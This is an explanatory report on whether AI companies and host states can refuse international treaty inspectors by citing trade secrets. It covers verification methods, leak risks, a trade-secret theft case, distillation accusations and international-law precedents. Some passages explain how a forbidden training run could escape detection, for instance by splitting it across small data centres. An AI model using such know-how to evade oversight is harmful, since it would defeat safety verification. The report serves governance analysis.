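# Trade secrets as a reason to refuse international inspection of AI developers

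## Why inspectors would need access to AI companies, and who can refuse

Under international inspection of AI developers, an international body would send officials into the companies and data centres that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to check that their work complies with an agreement between states. No such inspections take place yet. Researchers have proposed them because advanced AI could escape human control or make weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain, and because a government that restrains its own AI industry will want proof that its rivals are doing the same. A long-standing objection is that much of an AI company's value lies in information, and inspectors could take away what they learn. The company could refuse access for that reason, and so could the government of the country where it works.

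The *inspectorate* is the body that sends the inspectors. The *host state* is the state where the company or data centre is located. A *plea of commercial secrecy* is the claim that an inspection must stop or be narrowed because it would expose a company's trade secrets. Such a plea can be honest or hide a violation, and it is hard to tell which from outside.

### What an agreement might limit

The core of a modern AI system is a model, a set of up to trillions of numbers called *weights* that determine how the system responds to what a user types. Developers set the weights through a *training run*, a computation in which thousands of specialised chips process an enormous body of text, images and other data for weeks or months.

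The amount of computation used in training is the obvious thing to limit, since it requires hardware that is expensive, uses a lot of power and is hard to hide. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) examine an agreement that would ban training runs above a set amount of computation. They use size as a proxy for danger but concede that it may not be the best target. A milder agreement would allow large runs but require notice. An analysis in the online defence magazine War on the Rocks describes one in which the United States and China would each declare in advance any run above a certain size and let a joint body monitor it. Development would continue, but neither side could surprise the other so easily.

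Other limits concern the finished model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND that has not been formally peer reviewed, gives the example of a rule that every new leading model must be tested for how much it would help someone obtain weapons of mass destruction. If the tests showed an unmanageable risk, the developer would have to reduce it, and confirm the reduction with further tests, before releasing the model widely. An agreement could also require companies to protect their model weights from theft, because a rule about who may build a dangerous model achieves little if someone else can steal one.

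### Why the checking leads indoors

Satellites can find a large data centre, and its power supply gives some idea of how heavily it is being used, but neither reveals what the chips are computing. Scher and Thiergart think that power readings and similar outside measurements would probably not be enough to distinguish a forbidden training run from permitted work if a determined government were trying to disguise it.

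The alternative is to account for how the chips were used. A hypothetical data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month, and a forbidden run would need 2 million. If the operator's log accounts for 6.9 million chip-hours of permitted work, the remaining 300,000 are far too few to hide the run, provided that the log is true. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a verifier could check the log by rerunning a sample of the jobs in a data centre that both sides trust and comparing the results, but this would require the code and data for those jobs.

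Tests of dangerous abilities raise the same difficulty. An inspector who receives good test scores needs to know that the company actually uses the model that was tested, and the direct way to check is to compare the two sets of weights. Baker and colleagues conclude that, whatever the rule, much of the work is establishing which models, data and code a developer used, so that someone can run the right tests on them. Models, data and code are also the main items on their list of sensitive information that verification has to protect from theft.

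Better technology may ease this problem, and much of the research on AI verification aims to do that, but the technology is not ready. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that the vast majority of the approaches they reviewed still needed years of research, while inspectors who visit data centres, count chips and install cameras could start at once. They argue that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. The sooner states wanted an agreement, the more it would therefore depend on inspectors entering private buildings.

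### What counts as a trade secret

Three kinds of company property come up often in this debate. The weights are the most valuable, because anyone who copies them can run the model without having paid for the training. The architecture is how the model's parts are arranged and how data passes through them. The training data is the material the model learned from, along with the choices about what to include and in what proportion.

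Whether any of these is a trade secret depends on a legal test. Most countries belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO), and its agreement on intellectual property, known as TRIPS, obliges members to protect what Article 39 terms "undisclosed information". The information must meet three conditions:

- It is secret, in the sense that people who normally deal with that kind of information do not generally know it and cannot readily get it.
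- It has commercial value because it is secret.
- The person lawfully in control of it has taken reasonable steps, under the circumstances, to keep it secret.

Weights kept on a company's guarded servers easily qualify as trade secrets, but weights it has posted online for anyone to download fail the first condition, secrecy, however much the training cost. Much training data comes from public web pages. Under Article 39, though, information is secret if it is not generally known "as a body or in the precise configuration and assembly of its components", so a company's particular selection and mixture of data can be secret even though every page in it is public. Whether an architecture is secret depends on how much the company has published.

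The trade secret test applies to particular information, not to a whole company or building. Anyone who claims commercial secrecy without identifying that information has therefore not yet justified the claim.

### Four grounds for refusal

Governments can give several reasons at once for turning inspectors away, including commercial secrecy. Distinguishing four of these reasons is useful because each calls for a different answer.

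The worry about **commercial secrecy** is that a competitor will profit from what the inspectors see. The answer is to limit what inspectors look at, what they may write down and whom they may tell.

**National security** objections concern the state's own secrets. The analysis in War on the Rocks points out that one cluster of chips may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes. An inspector checking the size of a training run could learn how quickly the country can mobilise computing power and where its bottlenecks lie. Governments have refused inspections on this ground before. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to police a complete ban on nuclear tests, and Washington asked for seven. Inspectors could have distinguished underground explosions from earthquakes, but they could also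 have spied. The two sides never agreed on the number of inspections or on other points, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

A host state may cite **domestic law** as a reason to refuse inspection. For example, foreign officials may have no right to enter private premises, or a privacy statute may forbid showing them personal data in a training set. The official who cites these rules may be bound by them, but the state's own legislature made them and can change them.

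**Scope** is the claim that the site lies outside the agreement. Suppose that inspections cover only data centres above a certain number of chips, and an operator says that it falls below the threshold. This objection does not rely on secrecy. The answer depends on the treaty's wording and on a count of the chips, which may itself require a visit. The threshold matters because, as Scher and Thiergart warn, several modest sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out one large training run together. They conclude that monitors may have to watch even relatively small data centres.

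In practice, commercial and military reasons for refusing inspection can be hard to separate. States negotiated for years over a system to verify the Biological Weapons Convention, and the talks failed amid disputes over commercial confidentiality, defensive military research on biological agents, and export controls. A government that wants to hide military work also has a reason to cite company secrets, because doing so admits nothing about the military. If the inspectorate responds with tighter confidentiality rules, the government may then give a different reason for refusing. That would be some evidence that the first reason was insincere, but only weak evidence, because a site can hold both company and state secrets.

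### Who is refusing

Treaties bind states, and companies come under them through national law. Under the arrangement in the War on the Rocks analysis, each government would require its laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records, and a jointly governed secretariat would receive a narrow set of reports drawn from those records.

When a guard at a data centre turns an inspector away, the treaty has not necessarily failed, because the host state can still order the company to comply, fine it, or send police with a warrant. The refusal is the company's alone if the state does so promptly, but it becomes the government's if the state does nothing or sides with the company. In principle, a company may also be willing to admit inspectors, perhaps to reassure its customers, but be forbidden to by its government, for example because the defence ministry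 rents part of the building.

A company based in one country can train its models in a rented data centre in another. The second country is then the host state, and its government may know little about the company's work and may have no strong wish to defend its secrets. The company's home government may care a great deal about those secrets but have no authority over the data centre. An agreement between the United States and China alone would not cover data centres in other countries.

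### Managed access and adverse inference

Two ideas from law and arms control bear on what happens after someone says no.

*Managed access* is inspection under agreed limits that protect unrelated secrets. For example, a fire inspector can check all the wiring in a psychiatrist's office without learning anything about the patients if the psychiatrist locks away their files, switches off the computer screen and leads the inspector to the fuse box. In a data centre, the equivalent might be a fixed route, covers over other customers' racks, and permission to count chips but not to photograph the cabling.

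*Adverse inference* means treating a party's refusal to show evidence as a sign that the evidence would count against it. If a tenant sues after falling on a dark staircase, and the landlord refuses to hand over the recording from a camera above the stairs, the judge may conclude that it shows a broken lamp. That conclusion is less safe if the landlord has another reason to refuse, such as the privacy of a neighbour's visitors who also appear in the recording. If the judge offers to have the visitors blurred and the landlord still refuses, their privacy no longer explains the refusal.

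Baker and colleagues apply this to AI in a footnote. A developer that breaks the rules may refuse to cooperate, so inspectors never see the violation. An agreement could presume a violation from the refusal, as states do in nuclear non-proliferation. It could also make refusal itself a breach of procedure. This is simpler, because the inspectorate would only have to show that it had a right to enter and that someone stopped it, without having to guess what was inside.

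### Where things stand in late 2026

No treaty provides for international AI inspectors, and no international inspectorate exists. National bodies such as the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute test some companies' models by agreement with them, and the European Commission's AI Office can demand access to certain models under EU law. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, are holding talks.

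The United States and China held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, during trade consultations in the United States, according to a Chinese Commerce Ministry announcement reported in Global Times's *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, citing the Chinese foreign ministry, reports that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at a summit in Washington a few days later to continue the dialogue, with another round in November, and to set up a channel for warnings about AI incidents. The US government uses the term "super intelligence" where the Chinese government uses "AI".

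In a speech on 10 November, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Exchanging methods requires much less access than letting the other side's experts apply them. A week later, EconoTimes noted in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that public statements still did not specify who would staff the warning channel or what would follow an alert. Even a warning channel raises the question of company secrets. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told reporters for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need domestic rules obliging companies to report serious incidents, and that the channel's durability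 would depend on how it protected sensitive information.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, they agreed that humans must take part in any major military decision that involves AI. However, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Trump has also declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, which would presumably include an international inspectorate. China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, as its foreign ministry repeated in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

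The Taiwanese news site UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("The China-US AI dialogue takes the stage") that the next round would be on 27 November and that preparations were still running through the trade talks. After the September summit, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, suggested that its limited results might be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.

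## What AI companies keep secret, and how an inspection could expose it

If the United States and China ever agreed to admit inspectors, companies in both countries would want to know what secrets the inspectors could take home. That would depend on the kind of secret, because a company can protect a file of a trillion numbers much more easily than an idea that takes one sentence to explain.

The table covers six kinds of information that AI developers normally keep secret. The last column lists the treaty rules that depend on each kind, all of which are still proposals. When a company objects to an inspection, that column is the place to start, because inspectors have no grounds to see a secret that no treaty rule depends on.

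| Secret | What a rival gains | How an inspection could leak it | Treaty rule that would need it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | A working copy of the model without the cost of training it | Copying to a drive or over a network; many queries can copy some of the model's abilities | Tests for dangerous abilities; checks that the model in use is the one tested |
| Architecture and training methods | Better results from the same chips, in this model and later ones | Memory, notes, photographs of a screen or whiteboard, conversations with staff | None directly, though it may help in checking the declared size of a run |
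| Training data | A ready-made collection, or the recipe for one | Copying; memory, for the sources and their proportions | Limits on what a model may learn from; reruns of sample jobs |
| Training code and settings | Months of trial and error saved | Copying, photographs; memory, for the main settings | Reruns of sample jobs, under a limit on the size of training runs |
| Records of computing use | The size and timing of the next model, and the company's spare capacity | Copying of logs; measurements of power use and other hardware activity | Limits on the size of training runs, or a duty to announce them |
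| Customer data | The customers' own plans and secrets | Copying or reading of conversations and files | Hardly any; perhaps a limit on military use |

### What each secret is worth

A rival who copied a model's weights could run the model, retrain it for other purposes, and remove the refusals its developer trained into it. The rival could also learn from the weights how the model's parts fit together, but little about the data and settings used to train it, so the copy would lose value as better models came out. Some developers publish their weights but keep their data and methods secret.

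An architecture or a training method is an idea, and a good one keeps its value for longer. In November 2026 the Chinese developer Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, released a model with 750 billion parameters (individual weights). The company claims that a new design lets this model match others with two to three trillion, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. If the claim is true, the model does the same work at between a quarter and three-eighths of the size, and a competitor would pay a great deal for an explanation of the design, which might fill only a few pages.

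Treaty rules barely affect ideas of this kind. The main exception is power readings, because an inspector must know roughly how a job uses the chips to judge whether a cluster's electricity use fits the job its operator declared. Baker and colleagues list this estimate among the unsolved research problems.

Nobody could memorise a whole collection of training data, but an inspector could remember that a company used a lot of one source and left out another. Some companies may also want to keep outsiders away from their data because it could contain material they had no right to use, such as the answers of a competitor's model. An inspector might be able to confirm that, but the company could still claim the collection as a trade secret, and the claim might be valid.

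Training code includes the software that keeps thousands of chips working on one job. Training settings are choices such as how much data the model processes at a time and how far each step changes the weights. The important settings may fit on a single page, and a rival who has them can skip many failed experiments. Rerunning sample jobs in a data centre that both sides trust would keep the code from inspectors, but a copy would still leave the company's own machines.

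Of the items in the table, a limit on training runs depends most directly on records of computing use. A competitor could learn from them when a run started and how large it was, and so roughly when to expect the next model. In November, Reuters obtained similar facts about two Chinese companies, but only from anonymous sources. They said, in the report carried by The Business Times, that Z.AI's next flagship model would have roughly 3 trillion parameters and was behind schedule, and that Moonshot AI's might slip to the middle of 2027. Such secrets lose their value quickly. The date of a training run is worth very little once the model is on sale, so an inspectorate could receive some records late without much loss to either side.

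Customer data belongs mostly to people outside the company. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) is a report by Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models. While investigating misuse, Anthropic's staff came across draft grant applications for virus research and a scientist's progress reports on a state research programme. An inspectorate with access to such conversations would hold the secrets of people who have no part in the treaty. Few of the proposed rules would require this access, but a limit on military uses of AI, which Baker and colleagues include among the possibilities, might require some evidence of who uses a model and for what.

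### How the secrets could leave the building

An inspector can copy files, photograph screens or remember what they see. Interviews with staff, which Baker and colleagues count among the methods that need no new technology, are particularly risky. For example, an engineer who has to explain why a training run used less power than expected may reveal the technique that made it efficient.

A power meter reveals far less than a device that intercepts the data passing between chips. Such a device could pick up pieces of the model and of the material it is processing. Baker and colleagues want both sides to vet these devices, with tight limits on what the devices can do. They also warn that verification without enough restraint could itself compromise sensitive information.

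Large secrets are much harder to take out of an inspected area than small ones. The weights of a model with 1 trillion parameters, each stored as one byte, fill 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. If the company let data out of the area only through a link capped at 1 megabit (1 million bits) per second, sending the weights would take 8 million seconds, or about 93 days, with nothing else using the link. At the same precision, the weights of a model with 2.8 trillion parameters would take about 259 days.

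Without the cap, someone could send the 1-terabyte file over an ordinary office connection of 1 gigabit per second in under two and a quarter hours. The file would also fit on a drive smaller than a finger, so the company would have to search visitors and block the ports on its machines. These are ordinary precautions, and none of them depends on trusting the inspector.

Suppose an inspector overhears that the company trains its model on data in a certain order, and that this halves the computation needed. A description of the trick would take up about 100 bytes and cross the capped link in less than a thousandth of a second. But the inspector can simply remember it, and no search at the door will find it. A duty of confidentiality and a ban on working for competitors may deter inspectors from passing it on, but nobody can check what they say to a former colleague five years later.

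Model weights are easy to guard physically against visitors, but it is harder to keep visitors from learning ideas. A company has a poor argument if it cites its weights to refuse a visit in which nobody touches the machines that hold them. The worry about ideas is more reasonable, but it mostly concerns what inspectors read on screens and hear from engineers, and it hardly applies to counting chips.

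### The theft of Google's supercomputer designs

Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, took know-how that securing model weights does not protect. According to trial evidence summarised in the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential documents to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023, then downloaded them to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned. The documents described Google's custom AI chips, a network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The department's list of stolen secrets does not include any model's weights.

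At 3,000 characters a page, two thousand pages come to about 6 megabytes of plain text, which would cross the capped link in 48 seconds. Diagrams would lengthen the transfer, but not by weeks.

While still at Google, Ding founded a company in China called Zhisuan. One of its documents said of Google's computing platform, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Prosecutors also alleged that, while Ding was in China promoting the company, an intern used his Google identity card to make it look as if Ding was in the office.

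In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. In August, the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence of that intent or knowledge but let the theft convictions stand (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He then sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026).

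The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing his conviction. The theft is therefore proved, subject to appeal, but the claim that he stole for the Chinese government is not.

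It is even less clear whether anyone in China profited. In October the US State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four other Chinese firms, saying that Zhisuan had knowingly taken part in the theft or benefited from it. No jury has tested that finding. MiraclePlus, a start-up programme that was also sanctioned, denies ever investing in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. China's commerce ministry said that the country's AI achievements had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets.

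Ding's case partly supports companies' fears, since it shows that engineering documents are worth stealing and easy to move. But Ding was an employee with an account on Google's network, and he uploaded files for most of a year. An inspector on a fixed route with no account would have far less opportunity. A company that already runs this risk with thousands of employees needs to explain why a handful of visitors would be worse. A partial answer is that the company chose its employees and can take them to court, whereas an inspector may come from a rival state and have legal immunity.

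### Copying a model by asking it questions

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, and it requires no access to the developer's building. The method itself is legitimate, and leading developers routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Anthropic objects to competitors who distil its models covertly and in violation of its terms of service.

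In that February post, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. It based the attributions on internet addresses, technical details of the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. Anthropic says details of some requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. In a June letter to a US Senate committee, it accused Alibaba of nearly 29 million more exchanges, according to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank.

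The best-known dispute concerns Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that Moonshot launched on 16 July 2026. Within a week, White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable to build it. The News International's *US accuses China's Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic Fable* (2026) reports that he said Moonshot had developed a special platform for distilling American models on a large scale. He cited information held by the US government.

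Some evidence was public. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* ("The White House accused the Chinese creators of the most powerful open AI model, Kimi K3"). This suggests that K3's training data included text written by Claude. But the developer could have collected that text unintentionally, since the web contains a lot of it, and it may not have come from Fable in particular.

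Moonshot denied the accusation and credited changes to K3's architecture. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that other researchers pointed to the lack of evidence for the American claims. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, said at the time that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled his company's models.

In September OpenAI made its own accusation in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which describes attempts to extract "protected reasoning", the internal record of a model's work on a task, which the company withholds from users. The attempts peaked on 24 and 25 July, with 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. OpenAI linked the core of the activity to people associated with Moonshot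 but was unsure whether a single actor was behind all of it. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link. The peak came a week after K3's launch, so it cannot explain K3's abilities at launch.

In its September report, Anthropic made the more specific charge that over ten days Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. China's commerce ministry had already dismissed American accusations of large-scale distillation as having no factual or legal basis, according to The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов* ("Anthropic found 5,380 fictitious accounts").

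In November, Reuters cited a person familiar with the matter who said that Moonshot had begun distilling models from Google and Meta because data from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had become harder to get. Anonymous testimony is weak evidence, but this source was apparently not speaking for a competitor, and what they said fits the American companies' account. At least some Chinese developers have therefore probably distilled models covertly, but the claim that K3 owes its performance to Fable remains an allegation.

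Even successful distillation copies only part of what a developer has. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution think tank told VOA for *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that measures against distillation mainly affect the later stage of training, which refines how a model performs particular tasks. The large first stage, which builds the model's basic abilities, still takes enormous computing power.

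An inspector's tests for dangerous abilities also consist of questions to a model. A test of 10,000 questions would be a fifteenth the size of the smallest campaign in Anthropic's February post and less than a thousandth the size of the largest. If the model is already on sale, a rival could buy the same answers, so the developer has little to lose by allowing the test. But the rule that Baker and colleagues describe calls for tests before a model's wide release, when the answers may show abilities that competitors do not yet know about. Inspectors who read the model's hidden reasoning would also see something the company withholds from customers.

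## Whether a state can excuse itself by pointing to a company's rights

Suppose a state has promised in a treaty to admit inspectors but turns them away from a data centre, saying that the building is private property and that its laws protect the company's trade secrets. International law does not accept this excuse unless the treaty allows it, even if the inspection could expose real secrets.

No court has yet ruled on a refusal to admit AI inspectors, so the precedents come from disputes over ships, rivers, seabed mining and war crimes.

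### Domestic law is no justification

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets out the general rules on treaties, obliges states to perform their treaties in good faith (Article 26). Under Article 27, a state may not cite its internal law "as justification for its failure to perform a treaty".

China has joined the convention. The United States signed it but never ratified it, which makes little difference here because the rule is older than the convention and binds states as custom. In 1923 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, applied the rule to a refusal of access. Germany had promised in the Treaty of Versailles to keep the Kiel Canal open to ships of countries with which it was at peace. In 1921 it turned back the Wimbledon, a steamship carrying munitions to Poland, because German neutrality orders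 forbade such cargo. The court held that Germany could not use its own orders to escape a treaty duty.

The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, restated the principle in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. Under Article 3, only international law determines whether a state has breached an international duty, even if domestic law allowed or required the act. Under Article 32, a state cannot use domestic law to justify failing to end the breach or repair the damage. The articles are not a treaty, but the United Nations' *Materials on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2023) lists 453 instances, up to January 2022, in which international courts and other bodies referred to them or to their earlier drafts.

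Article 46 of the Vienna Convention contains a narrow exception. A state may argue that it never validly agreed to a treaty if its consent clearly violated a fundamental domestic rule about who has the power to conclude treaties. For example, a president might ratify an inspection treaty without the parliamentary vote that the constitution plainly requires. A trade secrets statute is not such a rule, so Article 46 does not cover it. Even a successful argument would normally undo the state's consent to the whole treaty, not just to the inspection it objects to. A state also loses the right to make this argument if it learns of the flaw and carries on as if the treaty were valid.

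Courts are a more likely obstacle. A company could ask a local judge to bar the inspectors, and the government could then say that its courts are independent and it cannot overrule them. But under the commission's Article 4, courts are organs of the state just as ministries are, so the injunction is an act of the state. Acts of provincial and local authorities are treated the same way. A government that expects such lawsuits needs to change its law before it promises access.

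### When a company's refusal is the state's responsibility

A company's refusal on its own is not legally an act of the state. It becomes one if the company is acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, according to Article 8 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility.

International law generally treats a state-owned company as separate from the state unless the company exercises public powers or the state uses its control to bring about the act in question. If a state-owned cloud provider in China refused entry to inspectors, for example, other countries would need evidence that the government had caused the refusal before they could attribute it to China.

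A state can also become responsible for private conduct by adopting it afterward. In November 1979 militants seized the United States embassy in Tehran. The International Court of Justice did not treat the seizure itself as Iran's act, but it held Iran responsible for failing to protect the embassy. The occupation became an act of the state when Ayatollah Khomeini and other Iranian authorities approved it and decided to prolong it. A minister does not adopt a company's refusal of inspection merely by saying that he understands its concerns, but a government that announces that the company will remain closed to inspectors probably does.

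In most disputes over inspections, however, nobody would need to prove that the company acted for the state, because the state has made a promise of its own. Whether a company's refusal breaks that promise depends on the treaty's wording. If the treaty obliges each state to *provide access* to every large data centre, the state breaks its promise when inspectors cannot get in, even if it was the company that kept them out. If the treaty only obliges the state to *take appropriate measures* so that companies cooperate, the state has promised due diligence, meaning a serious effort to bring about the result, and it can keep that promise even if the company still refuses.

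### Britain and the Alabama

The classic case on due diligence concerns private shipbuilders. During the American Civil War, a Liverpool yard built a warship for the Confederacy, the breakaway southern states, although Britain was neutral. American diplomats warned the British government during construction, but the government's order to detain the ship came too late. The ship, which became the Alabama, took on weapons near the Azores and reportedly captured and destroyed seventy American vessels.

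Britain and the United States sent the dispute to five arbitrators in Geneva. As *The Geneva Award in the "Alabama" Claims* records, they held in 1872 that Britain could not excuse its lack of diligence "on the plea of insufficiency of the legal means of action which it possessed", meaning that it was responsible even if its laws were too weak to stop the shipbuilders. All five found Britain at fault over the Alabama, although the British member refused to sign the award. Britain had to pay $15.5 million in gold for the damage done by the Alabama and other ships.

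A court in Nassau, in the British colony of the Bahamas, had acquitted another ship, the Florida. The arbitrators held that the acquittal did not relieve Britain of responsibility either. A government that blamed its judges for keeping inspectors out would be making much the same argument.

The arbitrators also wrote that a neutral government must exercise diligence in exact proportion to the risk that its failure would create for the countries at war. If the same standard applied to AI, a government that had received a specific warning about a forbidden training run would have to do more than a government dealing with a late form.

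The award is a limited precedent. The arbitrators applied rules that the two countries had agreed on in 1871 for this dispute, and Britain denied that those rules had been law during the war. Due diligence has never required a state to guarantee how private companies behave, and the arbitrators did not hold Britain responsible for every Confederate ship. They found it not responsible for the Georgia, the Sumter and several others, and responsible for the Shenandoah only from the time that ship recruited men in Melbourne.

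### How far due diligence reaches today

The International Court of Justice's judgment in *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010) showed how hard it can be to prove that a state was careless. Argentina complained of pollution from two pulp mills that Uruguay had authorised on a river the two countries share. The court held that due diligence requires a state to adopt suitable rules and enforce them vigilantly, including against private operators. In *The International Court of Justice's Judgement of 20 April 2010*, Maljean-Dubois and Richard (2017) count the judgment's clarifications on due diligence among its welcome contributions.

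Argentina nevertheless lost on pollution. The International Court of Justice found "no conclusive evidence in the record" that Uruguay had fallen short of due diligence in its handling of the mill that was built (quoted in Cariboni, 2010, *World Court Highlights Environmental Vulnerability of Uruguay River*). Argentina did better on procedure. The court found that Uruguay had breached a 1975 treaty by issuing the initial environmental permits without first telling a joint river commission about the projects. But Argentina got little more than that finding, and the mill stayed open.

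A country that suspects a secret training run would be in a worse position than Argentina, which could at least take samples from its own side of the river. If the treaty required only due diligence, the accusing country would have to prove, without seeing inside the building, that another government had been lax. A missed notification or a refusal to admit inspectors would be much easier to prove.

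The Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea set out the modern standard more fully in a 2011 advisory opinion on states that sponsor companies to explore for minerals on the deep seabed, beyond any country's territory. It said a sponsoring state must do its utmost to make the company obey the rules. The state must pass laws and enforce them, and a contract with the company is not enough. The standard can be stricter when the risk is higher or new knowledge appears. A state that meets the standard is not liable for the company's violations.

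A duty of due diligence would leave a gap in AI inspections. A government might meet that duty by passing a law that requires companies to admit inspectors and fining any company that refuses, even if a company paid the fine and still kept the inspectors out. Due diligence suits risks that a state cannot fully control, such as an accident on the seabed. A government usually has the power to get inspectors into a building, so a treaty can reasonably require it to do so.

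### Treaties that protect company secrets

A state has a stronger case if the treaty itself protects commercial secrets, because it is then relying on what the parties agreed rather than on its own law. The best-known examples come from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons.

Most IAEA safeguards agreements follow INFCIRC/153, a model from the early 1970s. Its paragraph 5 requires the agency to take every precaution to protect the commercial and industrial secrets it learns, and allows it to share information only within narrow limits. Inspectors are therefore expected to learn secrets, and the paragraph gives the state no right to withhold them.

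Other parts of the model do let a state narrow what inspectors see. Paragraph 8 limits the agency to the minimum information it needs and lets it examine especially sensitive design documents on the state's premises, so they never leave the country. Under paragraph 46, a state can ask for a special accounting area around a commercially sensitive stage of a process. Inspectors then measure the nuclear material entering and leaving the area without studying the process inside. A similar arrangement might suit a data centre, where inspectors could record the chips and electricity used without reading the training code.

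The Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement based on a 1997 model, gives the agency wider information and access. If a state asks, Article 7 requires the agency and the state to arrange managed access to protect "proprietary or commercially sensitive information". But the arrangements must not stop the agency from doing what is necessary to give credible assurance that the location contains no undeclared nuclear material or activities. A state can therefore cover a control panel or steer inspectors away from an unrelated machine, but it cannot use Article 7 to keep them from finding out whether someone enriched uranium in the room.

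Article 7 therefore permits narrower access but not refusal. But the two sides must agree on the arrangements, so a state that wants to delay can keep haggling over what to cover. The older model partly remedies this in its paragraph 18, which lets the agency's governing board call on a state to take an essential and urgent step without delay, even while a dispute about it is pending. The board cannot force entry, but after that call the state can no longer say that it is merely waiting for the dispute to end.

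The Additional Protocol also sets a weaker obligation for some locations away from declared nuclear sites. A state that is "unable" to provide access to them must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency by other means. A government could try to argue that it is unable because the owner refuses and domestic law gives it no power to enter. An AI treaty that copied this wording would bring back domestic law as an excuse.

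The Chemical Weapons Convention probably comes closer than any other arms control treaty to accepting a company's rights as a reason to limit an inspection. When one member demands a challenge inspection of another, the inspected state must allow the greatest degree of access, taking into account any constitutional duties it has concerning property rights and searches. If it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the concern in some other way, and it may not use these provisions to hide a violation.

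### How a court handled a secrecy claim

In 1997, the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia ordered Croatia to produce documents for the upcoming war crimes trial of Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat commander. Croatia refused, arguing that only Croatia could judge what its national security required.

The tribunal's appeals chamber agreed with Croatia that it could not subpoena states, because it had no means of punishing them. But it held that it could issue binding orders to them, and that a state could not withhold evidence simply by citing national security. Otherwise, states might withhold documents that would decide a trial.

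The chamber then suggested how a state acting in good faith could protect its secrets. A single judge would examine the documents in a closed hearing, with only the state represented and no transcript. The state could supply its own certified translations, so that the tribunal's translators would not need to see the originals. The judge would return, without filing, any document that was irrelevant or whose relevance was outweighed by the need for secrecy. The state could black out parts of the remaining documents and explain why in a signed statement. In exceptional cases, a state could hold back a document of little relevance if the responsible minister swore that he had examined it personally, and also summarised its contents and gave reasons for withholding it.

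Inspectors could borrow this method. If a company says a log would reveal its training recipe, it could show the log to one technically qualified referee, who would tell the inspectors only whether it supports the declared size of the training run. Inspectors would also have a stronger case for access than the tribunal did, because commercial secrets are usually a weaker reason to withhold evidence than military ones. But the UN Security Council created the tribunal under powers that bind every member state, whereas a treaty-based AI inspectorate would depend on the consent of the states it inspects.

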